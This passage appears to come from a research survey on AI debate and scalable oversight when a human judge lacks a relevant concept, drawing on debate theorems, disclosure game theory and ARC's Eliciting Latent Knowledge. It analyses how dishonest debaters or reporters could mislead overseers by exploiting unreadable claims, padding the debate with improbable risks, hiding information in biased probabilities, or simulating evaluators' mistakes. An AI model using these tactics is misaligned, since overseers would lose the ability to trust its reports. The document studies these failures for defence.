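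Irving and colleagues concede much of this. They admit that arguments may depend on concepts beyond the judge, and warn that an argument might use a method of reasoning that people do not yet know, just as they once did not know about probability. The debater would then have to convince the judge that the method is sound, which they accept may be impossible. They take the complexity results as a sign that a sufficiently sophisticated judge could overcome these difficulties under simple conditions. But they add that the results may not apply to powerful, informal reasoning, or to people who cannot formalise their own standards of judgement.

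### A judge with a third answer

Suppose that the judge can also return "?" when a statement means nothing to them. In this constructed example, Alice and Bob debate how many of the plant's last 1,024 shifts had R under way. The true number is 80, and both debaters know which shifts they were. They halve the set of disputed shifts ten times, until a single shift is left. Alice asserts that R was under way during that shift, and Bob denies it. The judge looks at the temperature record and returns "?". One of the debaters has to win, so the rules must determine how "?" counts.

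Suppose the judge rules against whichever debater asserts R. Bob can then defeat any answer above zero, even the true one. He keeps choosing smaller ranges in which Alice claims some R, until they reach a single shift where she must assert it and he denies it. An answer of zero is safe, because Bob could attack it only by asserting R himself. Perfect play therefore always leads to the answer that R never happened, whatever the records contain, and honest cases that need the concept always lose.

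If "?" counts in favour of the debater who asserts R, the bias reverses. If Alice gives any answer below 1,024, she must call at least one shift free of R, and Bob can win by asserting that R happened on that shift. Her only safe answer is that R happened on every shift. A debater could win the same way with an invented word that refers to nothing.

Deciding the debate by coin toss removes the judge's bias, but the verdict then carries no information about the answer. If one debater has to defend the true count and the other a false one, the verdict is right half the time. If the debaters choose their own answers, as Irving and colleagues intend, neither has any reason to prefer 80 to any other number.

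How much harm this does depends on which mistakes are serious. Suppose R has a probability of 0.10, as in the plant's original figures, and on every shift one debater argues for shutdown by asserting R.

| How "?" counts | What the overseer does | Shifts judged correctly for R | Average value per shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Against the debater who asserts R | Always continues | 90% | −5.95 |
| For the debater who asserts R | Always shuts down | 10% | 0 |
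| By coin toss | Shuts down half the time | 50% | −2.98 |
| The overseer can recognise R | Shuts down when R is under way | 100% | 4.05 |

The sceptical rule is right about R on nine shifts out of ten but still has the worst result, because all its mistakes happen on shifts when the plant fails. An experiment that scored judges only on accuracy would favour it.

These rules are all consistent with the theorem. Each one turns the judge with three answers into a judge with two, and perfect play then solves the problem that the new judge defines, which is no longer the problem about R.

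Playing the debate twice, with every "?" counted as a win for Alice the first time and for Bob the second, shows whether the unreadable claims matter. If the same debater wins both times under perfect play, they made no difference. For example, the debate might be about whether R happened on more than 50 shifts, when it actually happened on 80 and the overseer can read all but ten of the records. Alice, who argues that it did, can win even if all ten count against her, because at least 70 shifts remain. If the winner changes between the two runs, the answer depends on something the judge cannot read, but the test does not reveal which debater is right.

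Irving and colleagues come closest to a third answer when they discuss ignorance. They want the judge to reward a debater who admits that a question is too hard and successfully argues that the admission is justified. In a board game, Alice might say that a debate of 100 moves is too short to show who wins, and then prove it by holding out for 100 moves. Even a novice can count the moves. It is much harder to prove that a concept is beyond the judge, because the judge would have to assess how far they are from understanding it.

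A judge who returns "?" has at least noticed the problem, but a judge can also misunderstand a claim without noticing. The overseer who took "autocatalytic" for a warning about the pump would inspect the pump, find it sound and return 0. The two-run test would miss this mistake because it counts "?" answers, and there would be none.

### Judges with a complete list of possible worlds

Later models assume different kinds of judge. *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (Kovařík and Carey, 2019) models the judge as a Bayesian. Its simplest model, feature debate, describes the world as an endless list of features, each with a value between 0 and 1. The question is about a quantity that depends on these features. Each debater gives an answer, and then the debaters take turns revealing the true values of N features each. The judge updates on what they reveal, and the debater whose answer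 is nearer to the judge's final estimate wins.

In their model, Kovařík and Carey assume that "the judge has access to the world-distribution", meaning the prior probabilities of all possible worlds, and can update them correctly. Given this, they prove that the debate favours the truth whenever the answer depends on at most N features, because either debater can reveal all of them, after which the judge's estimate must be right.

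The result does not hold when the judge is unaware of a relevant feature. Suppose the plant is unsafe if the pump is faulty or R is under way, and no other features matter. Suppose also that the pump is sound and R is under way. In a debate with N = 2, the honest debater reveals both facts. A judge with the full prior concludes that the plant is unsafe, but the overseer's prior covers only the pump, so the overseer concludes that the plant is safe. This is the largest error the model allows, and it occurs even though the honest debater has revealed everything relevant.

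Kovařík and Carey's general framework assumes less about the judge than feature debate does. It lets the judge reward the debaters in almost any way, and they suggest an extension in which the judge may ignore "suspicious or uninformative debates". That extension would allow a "?", but the guarantee about N features comes from feature debate, where the judge has a complete prior.

### Judges whose answers define what is correct

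The original debate theorem lets the honest debater use unlimited computing power. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) replaces this with a more realistic assumption. The honest debater needs little more computation than it would take to solve the problem, and still wins against a dishonest opponent with unlimited power. The verifier, a simple algorithm that runs the debate, consults a person only a fixed number of times, however long the computation is. For a legal contract, a person might read a few disputed sentences, whether the contract has ten pages or a thousand.

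The model represents human judgement as an oracle, a black box that takes a question and returns 0 or 1. Other well-known results on interactive proofs, in which one powerful prover convinces a weak verifier, fail when the computation has to consult a black box. Competition between two debaters avoids this failure. If a computation takes T steps and uses S units of memory, the debaters need time of order T log T. The verifier needs time of order S log T and asks the oracle a constant number of questions.

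The main condition in Brown-Cohen and colleagues is that the debaters must produce reasoning such that "careful human analysis could have been used to judge that the reasoning was correct". This covers a judge who has overlooked something. It might also cover a judge who lacks a concept but could learn it, since the analysis may be extensive and could include a course of study. But the protocol puts its few questions to an actual rater who has not taken the course, so any explanation of the concept would have to fit into the question, and longer questions take the verifier more time. The condition does not cover a concept that no amount of analysis would give a person.

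Formally, the theorem holds for any judge, because the oracle always returns a bit, but the meaning of "correct" changes with the judge. Zhang and colleagues observe that formal analyses of this kind treat the human's judgements as defining what is correct. If the overseer would call a shift with R "normal", then "normal" is the right answer in the model, and the honest debater is the one who defends it. Training would reward the same answer, because the debaters have to predict what a human rater would answer, and a debater who predicts the overseer's mistake will beat one who describes the reaction accurately.

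A second version of the model allows for human inconsistency by letting the oracle return 1 with some probability, which is one half for an overseer who guesses about R. The theorem applies only if the full computation returns 1 with probability above 2/3 when the true answer is yes and below 1/3 when it is no. If the result depends entirely on a single guess about R, that probability is also one half, so the guarantee does not apply.

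In *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate*, Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026) describe a protocol in which one debater states the probability that the next step of the computation produces a 1, and the other may challenge it. The verifier then samples the disputed step many times and compares the average with the stated probability. The number of samples does not grow with the length of the computation, although with the paper's constants it is about 20 million even in the mildest case. Repeated sampling averages out random error, but it does not help when the overseer lacks the relevant concept, because they will keep making the same mistake.

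Holland and colleagues keep the old form of the verdict, in which "the verifier outputs a decision bit", and study what else a debate can convey. In their example, a debater who has to show that a bridge is unsafe can use evidence that also hints at neglected maintenance, which nobody asked about. They prove that a debater can slightly bias its reported probabilities, in a pattern that depends on such a hidden fact, and still win about as often. Over a long debate, these biases can reveal a substantial amount of information.

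Their guarantee of a correct verdict comes from Brown-Cohen and colleagues, so it has the same limits when the judge is unaware. Their results about disclosure measure the information in what the verifier sees, whether or not anyone notices it or interprets it correctly. A transcript could therefore contain a great deal of information about R and leave the judge as unaware as before. The judge can also reach a correct verdict without learning the concept behind it.

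### When the debaters have to learn the judge

In most of these models, the debaters know how the judge will respond. Lechner and colleagues drop this assumption. Their debaters face a series of questions and have to learn from the verdicts what the judge accepts, without ever seeing the true answers. The verdicts are still yes or no, and a judge is valid only if every question has exactly one answer that the first debater can defend against every possible reply.

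Whether the judge meets this condition depends on the rule for "?". If an unreadable claim always loses, the judge can still be valid, because "R is not under way" is the one answer that a debater can always defend. The debaters can learn this judge perfectly, and they will learn to deny R. If an unreadable claim always wins, a debater can defend either answer with suitable jargon, so the judge is not valid and the guarantees do not apply.

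Lechner and colleagues also consider a judge who sometimes gives the wrong verdict. Suppose the best fixed method of learning makes at most d mistakes when every verdict is correct. They construct cases in which k wrong verdicts force a number of mistakes proportional to k × d. In ordinary online learning, where the learner sees the correct labels apart from k corrupted ones, the number of mistakes can stay close to k when k is large. Debate is more fragile because the learner has no true answers to check a bad verdict against.

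They also give a method that makes at most 16kd mistakes on average, so the expected number of mistakes is bounded if k is. Assuming a bounded k is reasonable for occasional lapses of attention. But an overseer who lacks the concept of R will misjudge every question that depends on it, so k keeps growing as long as such questions arise.

### Judges who are allowed to fail

If only a few leaf claims are unreadable, it might be enough to ask questions whose answers do not depend on them. Chen, Kalai and Xi develop a version of this idea with one AI system instead of two in *How to Avoid Debate* (2026). They object that debate requires two systems of equal ability, properly motivated to oppose each other, one of which is truthful. They prove that a single untrusted system can convince a verifier if the computation is robust, meaning that "the output does not change" when a small fraction of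 the oracle's answers are wrong. The verifier can then check a random sample of the answers. If the result tolerates errors in 1% of the answers, the most efficient protocol needs on the order of 100 human judgements.

The question whether R happened on more than 50 shifts was robust in this sense, because ten unreadable records could not change the answer. The question of the exact count is not robust. A dishonest debater could place the error in one of the ten unreadable records, and the whole dispute would then depend on that record. A random sample would usually miss the error, but the error would not change the answer to a robust question.

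Chen and colleagues think robustness is a natural requirement, since human judgement is unreliable. They suggest that designers could create it by rephrasing questions or by asking several people and taking the majority answer. A majority vote works if people make different mistakes, but if nobody on the panel has the concept of R, the majority will be wrong too. Their guarantee holds for an unaware judge only when the missing concept affects few answers and the result does not depend on them, so it does not cover a dispute whose outcome depends on R.

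Zhang and colleagues include the human's limits in their model. A person reviews a claim by one AI system and can accept it, reject it or ask another question. If the permitted rounds run out, the claim is rejected. The person's knowledge and tools form an information state that "stays fixed during the review." The person can ask only questions they can formulate from this knowledge and from what the AI system has already stated. A review can therefore bring up a premise the person had overlooked, but the model has no step in which the person learns a concept.

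The person may also carry out a check incorrectly. Let q be the highest chance that a false claim passes a check done properly, and c the lowest chance that the person does the check properly. A false claim then passes with a probability of at most

1 − c(1 − q)

Each passed check multiplies the evidence for the claim by the reciprocal of this number. The person accepts the claim once the evidence reaches 1/δ, where δ is the highest tolerable probability of accepting a false claim.

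Suppose q is 0.5 and δ is 0.05, so the evidence has to reach 20, and the AI system always answers honest questions adequately.

| Chance of doing a check properly (c) | Passed checks needed | Guaranteed chance of accepting a true claim |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 5 | 95% |
| 0.90 | 6 | 53% |
| 0.50 | 11 | 0.05% |
| 0 | No number is enough | 0% |

An overseer who cannot tell R from ordinary warming has a low c for any check that depends on the difference. The protocol still protects against accepting a false claim, as long as the value used for c does not overstate the overseer's ability. But it no longer guarantees that a true claim will be accepted, so in effect a claim the overseer cannot understand counts against the system that makes it.

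Whether rejecting the claim is safe depends on what the claim is. If an AI system argues that R is under way and the plant should shut down, the overseer will reject a true warning. If it argues that the plant is safe to run, rejection is the cautious outcome. But the guarantees cover only the claim as formalised, just as the conference organiser's checks covered only the listed requirements. An overseer who defines "safe" as "no pump fault" can correctly accept the claim that the plant is safe while R is under way.

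## Game theory of informing someone who is unaware

An overseer who has never thought of R will probably learn of it only if somebody mentions it, and whether anybody does depends on who would benefit. Economists have studied this question mostly in markets where sellers know the quality of their goods and buyers do not. Their best-known result is that buyers can usually infer from a seller's silence that the quality is poor.

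### Why silence gives a seller away

The economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each published a version of the argument in 1981. *From Design to Disclosure* (Ali, Kleiner and Zhang, 2024) describes their models as ones in which the seller can withhold evidence but cannot falsify it, and the buyer draws conclusions from whatever the seller leaves out.

Suppose inspectors rate every restaurant in a town 1, 2 or 3, and a meal's value to a diner equals the restaurant's rating. Half the restaurants are rated 1, a quarter 2 and a quarter 3. Each restaurant can post its rating in the window or keep it private. A diner who knows only these proportions values a meal at any given restaurant at 1 × ½ + 2 × ¼ + 3 × ¼ = 1.75.

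| Restaurants that keep quiet | Value of a meal at a quiet restaurant | Who would gain by posting |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 2 and 3 | 1.75 | 3 |
| 1 and 2 | 1.33 | 2 |
| 1 only | 1 | Nobody |

Restaurants with a score of 3 post it first, because diners would otherwise expect a 1.75. Diners then infer that any restaurant without a posted score has a 1 or a 2, so restaurants with a 2 post as well. Only those with a 1 stay silent, and diners can infer their score. Economists call this unravelling, and some have concluded from it that the law need not force firms to disclose.

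The argument requires every seller to want the buyer to think better of the goods. Ali and colleagues point out that this condition often fails. For example, a customer who proves to a monopolist how much she values a product will have to pay that much. They also list other obstacles economists have identified, including the cost of disclosure, doubt about whether the seller has any evidence, and naive buyers.

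Sellers can also be vague, for example by proving only that their quality is "2 or 3". *Prudent Rationalizability in Generalized Extensive-form Games with Unawareness* (Heifetz, Meier and Schipper, 2021) shows that unravelling still occurs if the buyer is cautious. Players reason in rounds, and in each round they discard any strategy that is not a best reply to some belief that gives positive probability to everything the other side might still do. The buyer ends up assuming the lowest quality that a certificate allows. Without this caution, a buyer could be certain that every vague certificate came from the best seller who might have issued it, and sellers could then benefit from being vague.

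### A buyer who does not know there is anything to disclose

A diner who has never heard of the ratings cannot infer anything from a window with no rating posted. In the model in *Dynamic Awareness*, such a diner still values a meal at 1.75. The best restaurants still post their rating and the worst still do not, but whether the middling ones post theirs now depends on how the diner will interpret a rating of 2.

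If the diner correctly reads a 2 as the middle of three grades, they value the meal at 2 and the restaurant gains by posting the grade. But the diner might assume that inspectors only pass or fail restaurants, and that a 2 is a fail. The diner then cannot tell a 2 from a 1 and values the meal at 1.33, so the restaurant would have done better not to post. A restaurant that earns whatever the diner thinks the meal is worth should post a 2 only if the chance of a correct reading is above 62.5%.

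Heifetz and colleagues give an example in which the buyer knows about one attribute and has never thought of another. In concrete terms, a company is buying used cars. It knows that maintenance matters but has never heard of turbochargers. Suppose a turbocharger makes a well-maintained car more desirable and a neglected one less so. The number of cars the company buys (the figures are invented) depends on what it knows:

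| The seller's cars | Bought with full knowledge | Bought if turbochargers never come up |
|---|---|---|
| Neglected, turbocharged | 1 | 2 |
| Neglected, no turbocharger | 2 | 2 |
| Well maintained, no turbocharger | 3 | 3 |
| Well maintained, turbocharged | 4 | 3 |

The company learns about the maintenance either way, because it still treats silence about maintenance as a bad sign. The seller of well-maintained turbocharged cars mentions the turbocharger and sells one more car. The seller of neglected turbocharged cars doesn't mention it, and also sells one more car than it would if the company were fully informed. A seller benefits from silence whenever the buyer's default assumption is more flattering than the truth.

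Francetich and Schipper (2025), in *Rationalizable Screening and Disclosure under Unawareness*, study a customer who hires a contractor but cannot conceive of everything that affects the contractor's costs. The contractor can raise the customer's awareness before she offers terms. If she is unaware only of high costs, every high-cost contractor tells her about them, because otherwise she would offer nothing worth accepting. For example, a homeowner who wants a wall removed may never have heard of asbestos. A contractor who has found some in the wall must tell her or turn down the job.

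When there are only three possible cost levels and the homeowner is unaware of the highest, the cheaper contractors also want to mention asbestos. Their own jobs involve none, but they look better by comparison with the expensive case and so get better terms. With more than three levels this may not hold, because the homeowner may concentrate on the expensive cases and offer no contract that suits a cheap one.

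If the homeowner is instead unaware of a cheap new technique, no contractor tells her about it. Contractors who use it earn more under the terms she would offer anyway, and those who don't would look worse by comparison if she knew about it. She cannot infer anything from their silence because she doesn't know there is a technique they could have mentioned.

### Can rivals fill the gap?

*Relying on the Information of Interested Parties* (Milgrom and Roberts, 1986) examines the common belief that competition between interested parties brings out all the relevant information. A sophisticated decision-maker who knows the relevant variables and the parties' preferences may not need competition at all. Competition is not generally enough for a decision-maker who is unsophisticated or poorly informed. But it can reduce or even remove the need for prior knowledge and strategic skill if the parties'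 interests are sufficiently opposed, or if the decision-maker is trying to advance the parties' welfare.

Opposed interests matter because even competitors sometimes want to hide the same thing. Two cigarette makers compete for smokers, but neither gains from telling them that smoking causes cancer.

Schipper and Woo (2019), in *Political Awareness, Microtargeting of Voters, and Negative Electoral Campaigning*, apply this kind of reasoning to voters who are unaware of some political issues and unsure where the candidates stand. Candidates may be vague or say nothing about an issue, but may not lie about their positions. Each voter chooses the candidate who seems closest to them on the issues that have come up. If candidates can send different messages to different voters, the result is the same as if every voter knew about every issue and every position. Schipper and Woo find that competition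 is essential for overcoming unawareness, but that uncertainty about candidates' positions would disappear even without it.

The result can fail if candidates have to send everyone the same message, probably because an issue may win over some voters and put off others, so a candidate will hesitate to raise it in public. It can also fail if voters do not reason well about why a candidate has told them something. Schipper and Woo find that negative campaigning, in which candidates reveal things about their opponents, restores the result in the second case. In presidential elections, it does so even when candidates can send only public messages.

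A debate before one judge is a favourable case by these standards. There is no wider audience to put off, each debater can attack the other's position, and one side's gain is the other's loss. As in Kovařík and Carey's feature debate, the debater whom the full facts favour can lay out all of them, which leaves the opponent with nothing to add that could change the verdict. The judge needs neither a list of contingencies in advance nor any skill at interpreting silence. But the argument depends on four conditions:

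- The debater whom the full facts favour knows those facts.
- The debaters' interests are opposed on the question the judge decides.
- Debaters can prove what they say, cannot fake proof, and have room to say all of it.
- The judge understands each fact as the debater meant it and weighs it correctly.

Some contingencies may still go unmentioned, but only ones that would not have changed the verdict. For example, if a broken pump already justifies shutting down the plant, nobody needs to bring up R.

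Francetich and Schipper describe two possible alternatives to rivalry. In the first, by Piermont (2024), a decision-maker rewards a single expert for revealing new aspects of a problem. In each round the expert chooses whether to reveal another contingency, and the decision-maker can take it into account in a new contract. In the second, by Pram and Schipper (2025), a mediator collects everything the parties are aware of and passes it back to them, and they revise their reports until nobody wants to add anything. Both schemes still require somebody to understand what the expert or the mediator has passed on.

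### R in a zero-sum debate

In the chemical plant example, the overseer values continuing at 4.5 before understanding R and at −5.95 afterward, so the debater arguing for shutdown has a strong incentive to name R.

The same incentive leads debaters to reveal good news. Suppose the overseer puts the probability of a pump fault at 0.10, so continuing looks worth 0.90 × 10 − 0.10 × 100 = −1. The tank has a type of relief valve that the overseer has never considered, and it makes half of all pump faults harmless. The debater arguing for continuing will mention the valve, because it raises the value of continuing to 0.95 × 10 − 0.05 × 100 = 4.5.

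Silence is a much greater danger in consultancy than in debate. A consultant assigned to argue for continuing has no reason to mention R, and the overseer will not find the omission suspicious. The overseer may question the consultant at length about the pump and receive only honest answers, yet never learn of R. Debate has a clear advantage when the judge could understand R from a single sentence, as with the coolant and the cleaning solvent.

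### When the judge hears only a word

Most of these models assume that people understand a message about something new as soon as they receive it. For example, a car buyer who hears about turbochargers immediately sees how they affect every kind of car, and a homeowner who hears about a higher cost level can plan for it at once. The restaurant model allows for misunderstanding, and *Dynamic Awareness* explains how it can arise.

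In that model, people can suspect that they are missing something without being able to say what. Their vague ideas of what is missing are represented by placeholders called shadow propositions. When someone hears a new term, they match it to one of these placeholders, and they may choose the wrong one.

Suppose the overseer has two vague ideas of what might be missing: "some further trouble with the pump" and "some danger that has nothing to do with the pump". On hearing "autocatalytic", the overseer matches it to the second idea with probability *a* and to the first with probability 1 − *a*. Suppose also that the pump is in fact sound, but R is likely enough to justify shutting down. The debater for shutdown has time for one argument and two to choose from:

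- Name R. An overseer who takes it as a separate danger shuts down. An overseer who takes it for pump trouble orders an inspection, finds the pump sound and continues. This argument wins with probability *a*.
- Point out that the pump has been noisy. The noise is harmless, but this argument persuades the overseer to shut down 40% of the time.

If *a* is 0.2, a debater who wants to win will talk about the pump. R again goes unmentioned, even though the two sides are still completely opposed and this debater is the one who would gain if the overseer understood R. When the argument about the pump succeeds, the overseer makes the right decision for a bad reason and remains unaware of R. A developer who looked only at the verdicts would count these debates as successes. But a debater who could raise *a* above 0.4 with a better explanation would name R.

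The opponent can also influence *a*. In the restaurant example only the restaurant speaks, but in a debate the side that wants the plant to continue can offer its own interpretation of the word. It might tell the overseer that this sort of trouble shows up first in the pump, so an inspection will settle the matter. The debaters then disagree about what the word means, and the overseer lacks the concept needed to judge between them.

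An unfamiliar term can be evidence even if nobody explains it. *Dynamic Awareness* describes an observer who sees someone take questionable actions and concludes that the person is irrational. If the observer then becomes aware of a fact they had never considered, they may think it more likely that the person had good reasons. Similarly, an overseer who thought an AI system was mistaken to keep arguing for shutdown might reconsider on hearing an unfamiliar technical term. This is weaker evidence in a debate, because the debater for shutdown would argue for it with or without good reasons and can easily produce unfamiliar terms.

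### Too many possibilities

A debater can also abuse a judge's willingness to consider new contingencies. Suppose the debater arguing for shutdown names five kinds of accident, each as bad as a pump failure and each with a real probability of 1 in 10,000. The overseer has no experience of them and gives each a probability of 1%. If the old contingencies keep their ratio of 19 to 1, continuing now appears to be worth 0.95 × 4.5 − 0.05 × 100, or about −0.7, so the overseer shuts down. With the correct probabilities, continuing would be worth about 4.4.

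The contractors who mention asbestos when their own walls contain none use a similar tactic. A rule against lying would not prevent it, because "this could happen" is true of all five accidents. The opponent has to bring the total back below 4.3%, the threshold for shutting down. If the debater names five accidents, the opponent has to show that one is negligible, but if the debater names ten, the opponent has to show that six are. The debater can name an accident in a sentence, while the opponent may need a paragraph to show that it is negligible, and the overseer has to understand the accident before the paragraph can help.

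A sceptical judge could reason as the cautious buyer does. A debater with strong evidence for one of the accidents would have presented it, so the judge should give an accident that is merely mentioned the lowest probability the evidence allows. This reasoning deals with the five accidents, but it also defeats a true warning about R when the debater has good evidence and the overseer cannot interpret it.

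If a debater could raise only a few new contingencies, or just one, they would have to pick those that would best withstand the opponent's reply, and the opponent could use every turn to respond to them. The drawback is that several small dangers can together justify a shutdown when none would alone, and the debater might not be allowed to name them all.

### What people do in experiments

Unravelling is often incomplete even in the laboratory, as Benndorf, Kübler and Normann (2025) note in *Information Unraveling and Limited Depth of Reasoning*. One suggested explanation is that senders do not think enough steps ahead. A middling restaurant, for example, posts its rating only if it foresees that the best restaurants will post theirs and that diners will then think less of those that do not. Another explanation, suggested in *Dynamic Awareness*, is that participants may be unaware of actions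 their opponent could have taken but did not.

The problem in the first explanation may be less serious for AI debaters than for human sellers, because capable debaters can probably think several steps ahead. Training the debaters does not help with the problem in the second explanation when that problem lies with the judge.

Heifetz and colleagues also doubt that equilibrium, the usual tool of game theory, suits people whose awareness changes during play. An equilibrium normally describes settled habits, which nobody can have formed for a situation they could not previously conceive of. AI debaters may learn which arguments win over thousands of training debates, but a judge who has just heard of R has had no chance to learn how to respond to it. The models are therefore probably a better guide to what debaters will choose to mention than to how a judge will respond.

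Li and Schipper (2017), in *Disclosure under Unawareness*, designed an experiment to test the theory. A seller can disclose verified information about two attributes of a good. In one version the buyer knows that both attributes exist, and in the other the buyer is unaware of the second. The theory predicts unravelling only in the first version, and Heifetz and colleagues report that the experiment gave this prediction some support. Li and Schipper define unawareness as a lack of conception, which is the condition that matters most for R. But a buyer in a laboratory game can presumably understand the second attribute as soon as it is mentioned, so the experiment tests whether sellers will disclose information and provides little evidence about a judge who hears the word and still thinks of the pump.

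## Thought experiments about honest explainers and a different picture of the world

Debaters who gain by hiding R, or by confusing the overseer about it, are only part of the difficulty. In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) use thought experiments about a guarded diamond to argue that people may fail to learn what an AI system knows even when every assistant that explains things to them is honest. They wrote it for the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit that works on aligning AI systems with human interests.

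### The diamond and the camera

An AI system guards a diamond in a vault full of sensors and mechanical devices. People can watch the vault through a camera, but they cannot operate the devices. The system's core is a predictor, a neural network that takes the camera's footage and a proposed sequence of actions, then outputs the video the camera would record next. People rate some of these predicted videos, another model learns to imitate their ratings, and the system searches for actions whose predicted video that model rates highly.

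Many possible actions are too complicated for people to follow. One sequence might let a thief take the diamond while the camera still shows it in place. The predicted video would look perfect, so the search could select that sequence. More cameras would help for a while, but Christiano and colleagues do not want safety to depend on people adding sensors faster than the search finds ways to fool the sensors.

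If the predictor correctly forecasts that the video will still show a diamond after a theft, some part of its calculations must reflect the tampering. The developers could add a reporter, an extra part of the network that reads those calculations and answers questions such as "Is the diamond in the room?" They would train it on cases simple enough for people to be sure of the answer, and hope that it stays honest in harder ones.

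Unlike R, the diamond is something everybody has a concept of. The person may lack only the concepts needed to understand how it disappeared.

### Translating and simulating

Christiano and colleagues suppose that the predictor and the person each reason with a Bayes net, a network of variables with arrows showing which depend on which. The predictor's net might have a variable for what is at each point in space. The person's net has a variable for where the diamond is, with values such as "in the vault" and "in a robber's bag". An honest reporter, which Christiano and colleagues call the direct translator, would go through the points, find the diamond and set the person's variable to match.

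Training might instead produce a human simulator. This reporter uses only the actions and the predicted video to work out what a person who saw them would conclude. In the simple training cases the person is always right, so both reporters give the same answers and score equally well. If the trainers mislabel even a few cases, the human simulator scores better because it reproduces their mistakes. Rewarding a debater for predicting an overseer's verdict likewise favors reproducing the overseer's mistakes.

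The rest of the argument is a game. A "builder" proposes a way to train the reporter, and a "breaker" describes a situation in which that training could produce a dishonest reporter. The situation must be possible but need not be likely.

### Better labels from a human operator

The builder's first idea is to have a trusted person operate the vault, try to fool the people watching, and then label what really happened. Suppose the camera's software has a hundred flaws that a person could discover. The operator thinks of flaws 7, 9 and 42 and exploits flaw 9. An observer thinks of flaws 12, 17 and 90, finds no sign of them and concludes that the diamond is safe. A reporter that simulates the observer now gets the answer wrong.

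The observer had overlooked a contingency, and would understand flaw 9 if the operator explained it. The breaker therefore proposes a reporter that simulates somebody who checks all hundred flaws. This reporter passes every test the operator can set, because the operator's tricks all use human concepts, and it fails only when an attack depends on something absent from the human net. Christiano and colleagues give the example of a computer whose memory can become corrupted under conditions that look innocuous, because of a fact about transistors (the tiny switches in a chip) that involves physical principles people do not understand.

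| What happens | Who can label it correctly | Direct translator | Simulated observer | Simulated perfect reasoner with human concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Everybody | Diamond present | Diamond present | Diamond present |
| A thief takes the diamond in full view | Everybody | Gone | Gone | Gone |
| A thief uses software flaw 9 | The operator | Gone | Diamond present | Gone |
| A thief uses the transistor effect | Nobody | Gone | Diamond present | Diamond present |

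Only the last row distinguishes the direct translator from the perfect reasoner, and nobody can label that row. An operator might trigger the transistor effect by accident, but would be as surprised as the observer.

### Better understanding from honest assistants

If the human net is too small, AI assistants could help people enlarge it. Debate is one of several methods that might train such assistants, and Christiano and colleagues assume for the sake of argument that these methods work. The assistants would then do science and describe their results as honestly as they can. An operator who learned about the transistor effect from them could stage a theft that uses it and label the outcome. This would expose a reporter that reasons only with the old concepts.

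The breaker replies that scientists may need far more effort to reach the knowledge the predictor has. The predictor learned through gradient descent, which automatically and repeatedly adjusts a network's internal numbers to reduce its errors, whether or not the adjustments make sense to anyone. Scientists change their picture of the world in steps that they understand, and there is no reason why the two processes should reach the same knowledge with the same effort. Christiano and colleagues compare training a more powerful AlphaFold with training a system that can also explain why a protein folds as it does. The second could plausibly require far more resources.

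In that case, assistants trained with roughly as much compute as the predictor could teach people everything they had found and still leave out the transistor effect. Training might then produce a reporter that simulates a very well-taught person. A debate between two such assistants would not help if neither had worked out an explanation.

### Adopting the machine's picture

People could also use gradient descent to make the discoveries and then adopt the result. In a speculative method called imitative generalisation, a computer searches possible changes to the human net for the one that lets people, with AI assistance, make the best predictions. The search also penalises changes that people consider improbable. The builder hopes that it will add the physics of transistors without changing "diamond" and "robber".

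The breaker answers with ontology mismatch, a difference in basic categories so deep that familiar terms have no counterpart. The best net for predicting videos might contain no variable for diamonds or robbers. Worse, it might use the old names for different things. People who adopted this net would predict the camera's footage very well but couldn't tell which part of the net, if any, was about the diamond.

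Christiano and colleagues give some tidy examples of mismatches between an AI system's concepts and people's. A system might model the world as atoms while people think in terms of solid objects, or predict the course of a society without referring to any individual's beliefs. They worry most about messy mismatches, where people would not recognise the system's categories as abstractions at all. When they wrote, researchers could recognise some computations inside large language models but could not make sense of many others.

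This case is harder than the plant example, where the AI system had all of the overseer's concepts and one more. The lattice of Heifetz and colleagues always contains a space rich enough to express both vocabularies, but under ontology mismatch neither party thinks in that space, so someone has to build it.

### A theorem about training by feedback

The human-operator and AI-assistant proposals both improve the people who label the data, and both fail in cases that even the improved people cannot judge. Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) prove a general result of this kind in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*. They use causal influence diagrams, which are Bayes nets with extra nodes for an agent's decisions and for the score that training rewards. An arrow into a decision shows what the agent can observe when making it. A variable is latent for the developers if they cannot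 observe it, so their feedback cannot depend on it directly.

An answer is truthful if it gives the variable's actual value, and honest if it gives the value that the agent considers most probable. An agent is robustly capable if it acts optimally however the environment's probabilities shift. Friedl and colleagues also define an evaluation simulator, which gives whatever answer the evaluator would believe. For example, an engineer might train an agent to say whether pieces of code are correct. If the engineer labels every training example correctly, an agent that says whether the code works earns the same score as one that says what the engineer would say. The two agents give different answers later, on code with a bug too subtle for the engineer to notice.

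Friedl and colleagues prove two things:

- If the evaluator makes mistakes during training and the agent can learn their pattern, every robustly capable agent is an evaluation simulator.
- If the evaluator makes no mistakes during training but would make some elsewhere, a training method that does not favour one robustly capable agent over another may still produce an evaluation simulator.

The second result shows that the failure is possible but doesn't give its probability. It also doesn't rule out methods that favour some agents because of how they work internally. Christiano and colleagues consider several. A penalty on complexity could stop favouring the translator over the human simulator as the predictor grows. The simulator has to contain a whole model of human reasoning, while the translator needs only a kind of dictionary, but the model has a fixed size and the dictionary could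 keep growing with the predictor. They think a penalty on computing time is more promising because the translator can reuse work the predictor has already done, although they can still imagine cases in which the simulator is faster.

Friedl and colleagues set ontology mismatch aside by assuming that the agent and the developers use the same variables. They ask what it would mean to answer honestly about a variable that corresponds to nothing in one's own model. Their evaluator can be uncertain which possibility is true, but is aware of all of them. Still, their proofs depend on whether an agent can predict the evaluator's feedback, and an overseer who always takes R for ordinary warming is very predictable.

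### Relaxing the two demands

Christiano and colleagues ask for a method that works whatever the network learns, and that needs only slightly more computation than training the system without safeguards. Both demands are strict, and the counterexamples depend on them.

"Eliciting Latent Knowledge" insists on the worst case because a method that works on today's systems might fail soon after systems surpass people, with little warning. If a method doesn't have to work in the worst case, training on easy questions might be enough. Networks might usually learn direct translation, and the breaker's examples don't show how often they would learn anything else. Developers could also train only weaker systems, using debate or similar methods on tasks that break down into pieces people understand, and have those systems help with later ones. How much a missing concept matters then depends on how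 often real decisions involve something like the transistor effect, which a thought experiment can't show. In 2021 Christiano put the chance that a worst-case solution is possible at perhaps 50%.

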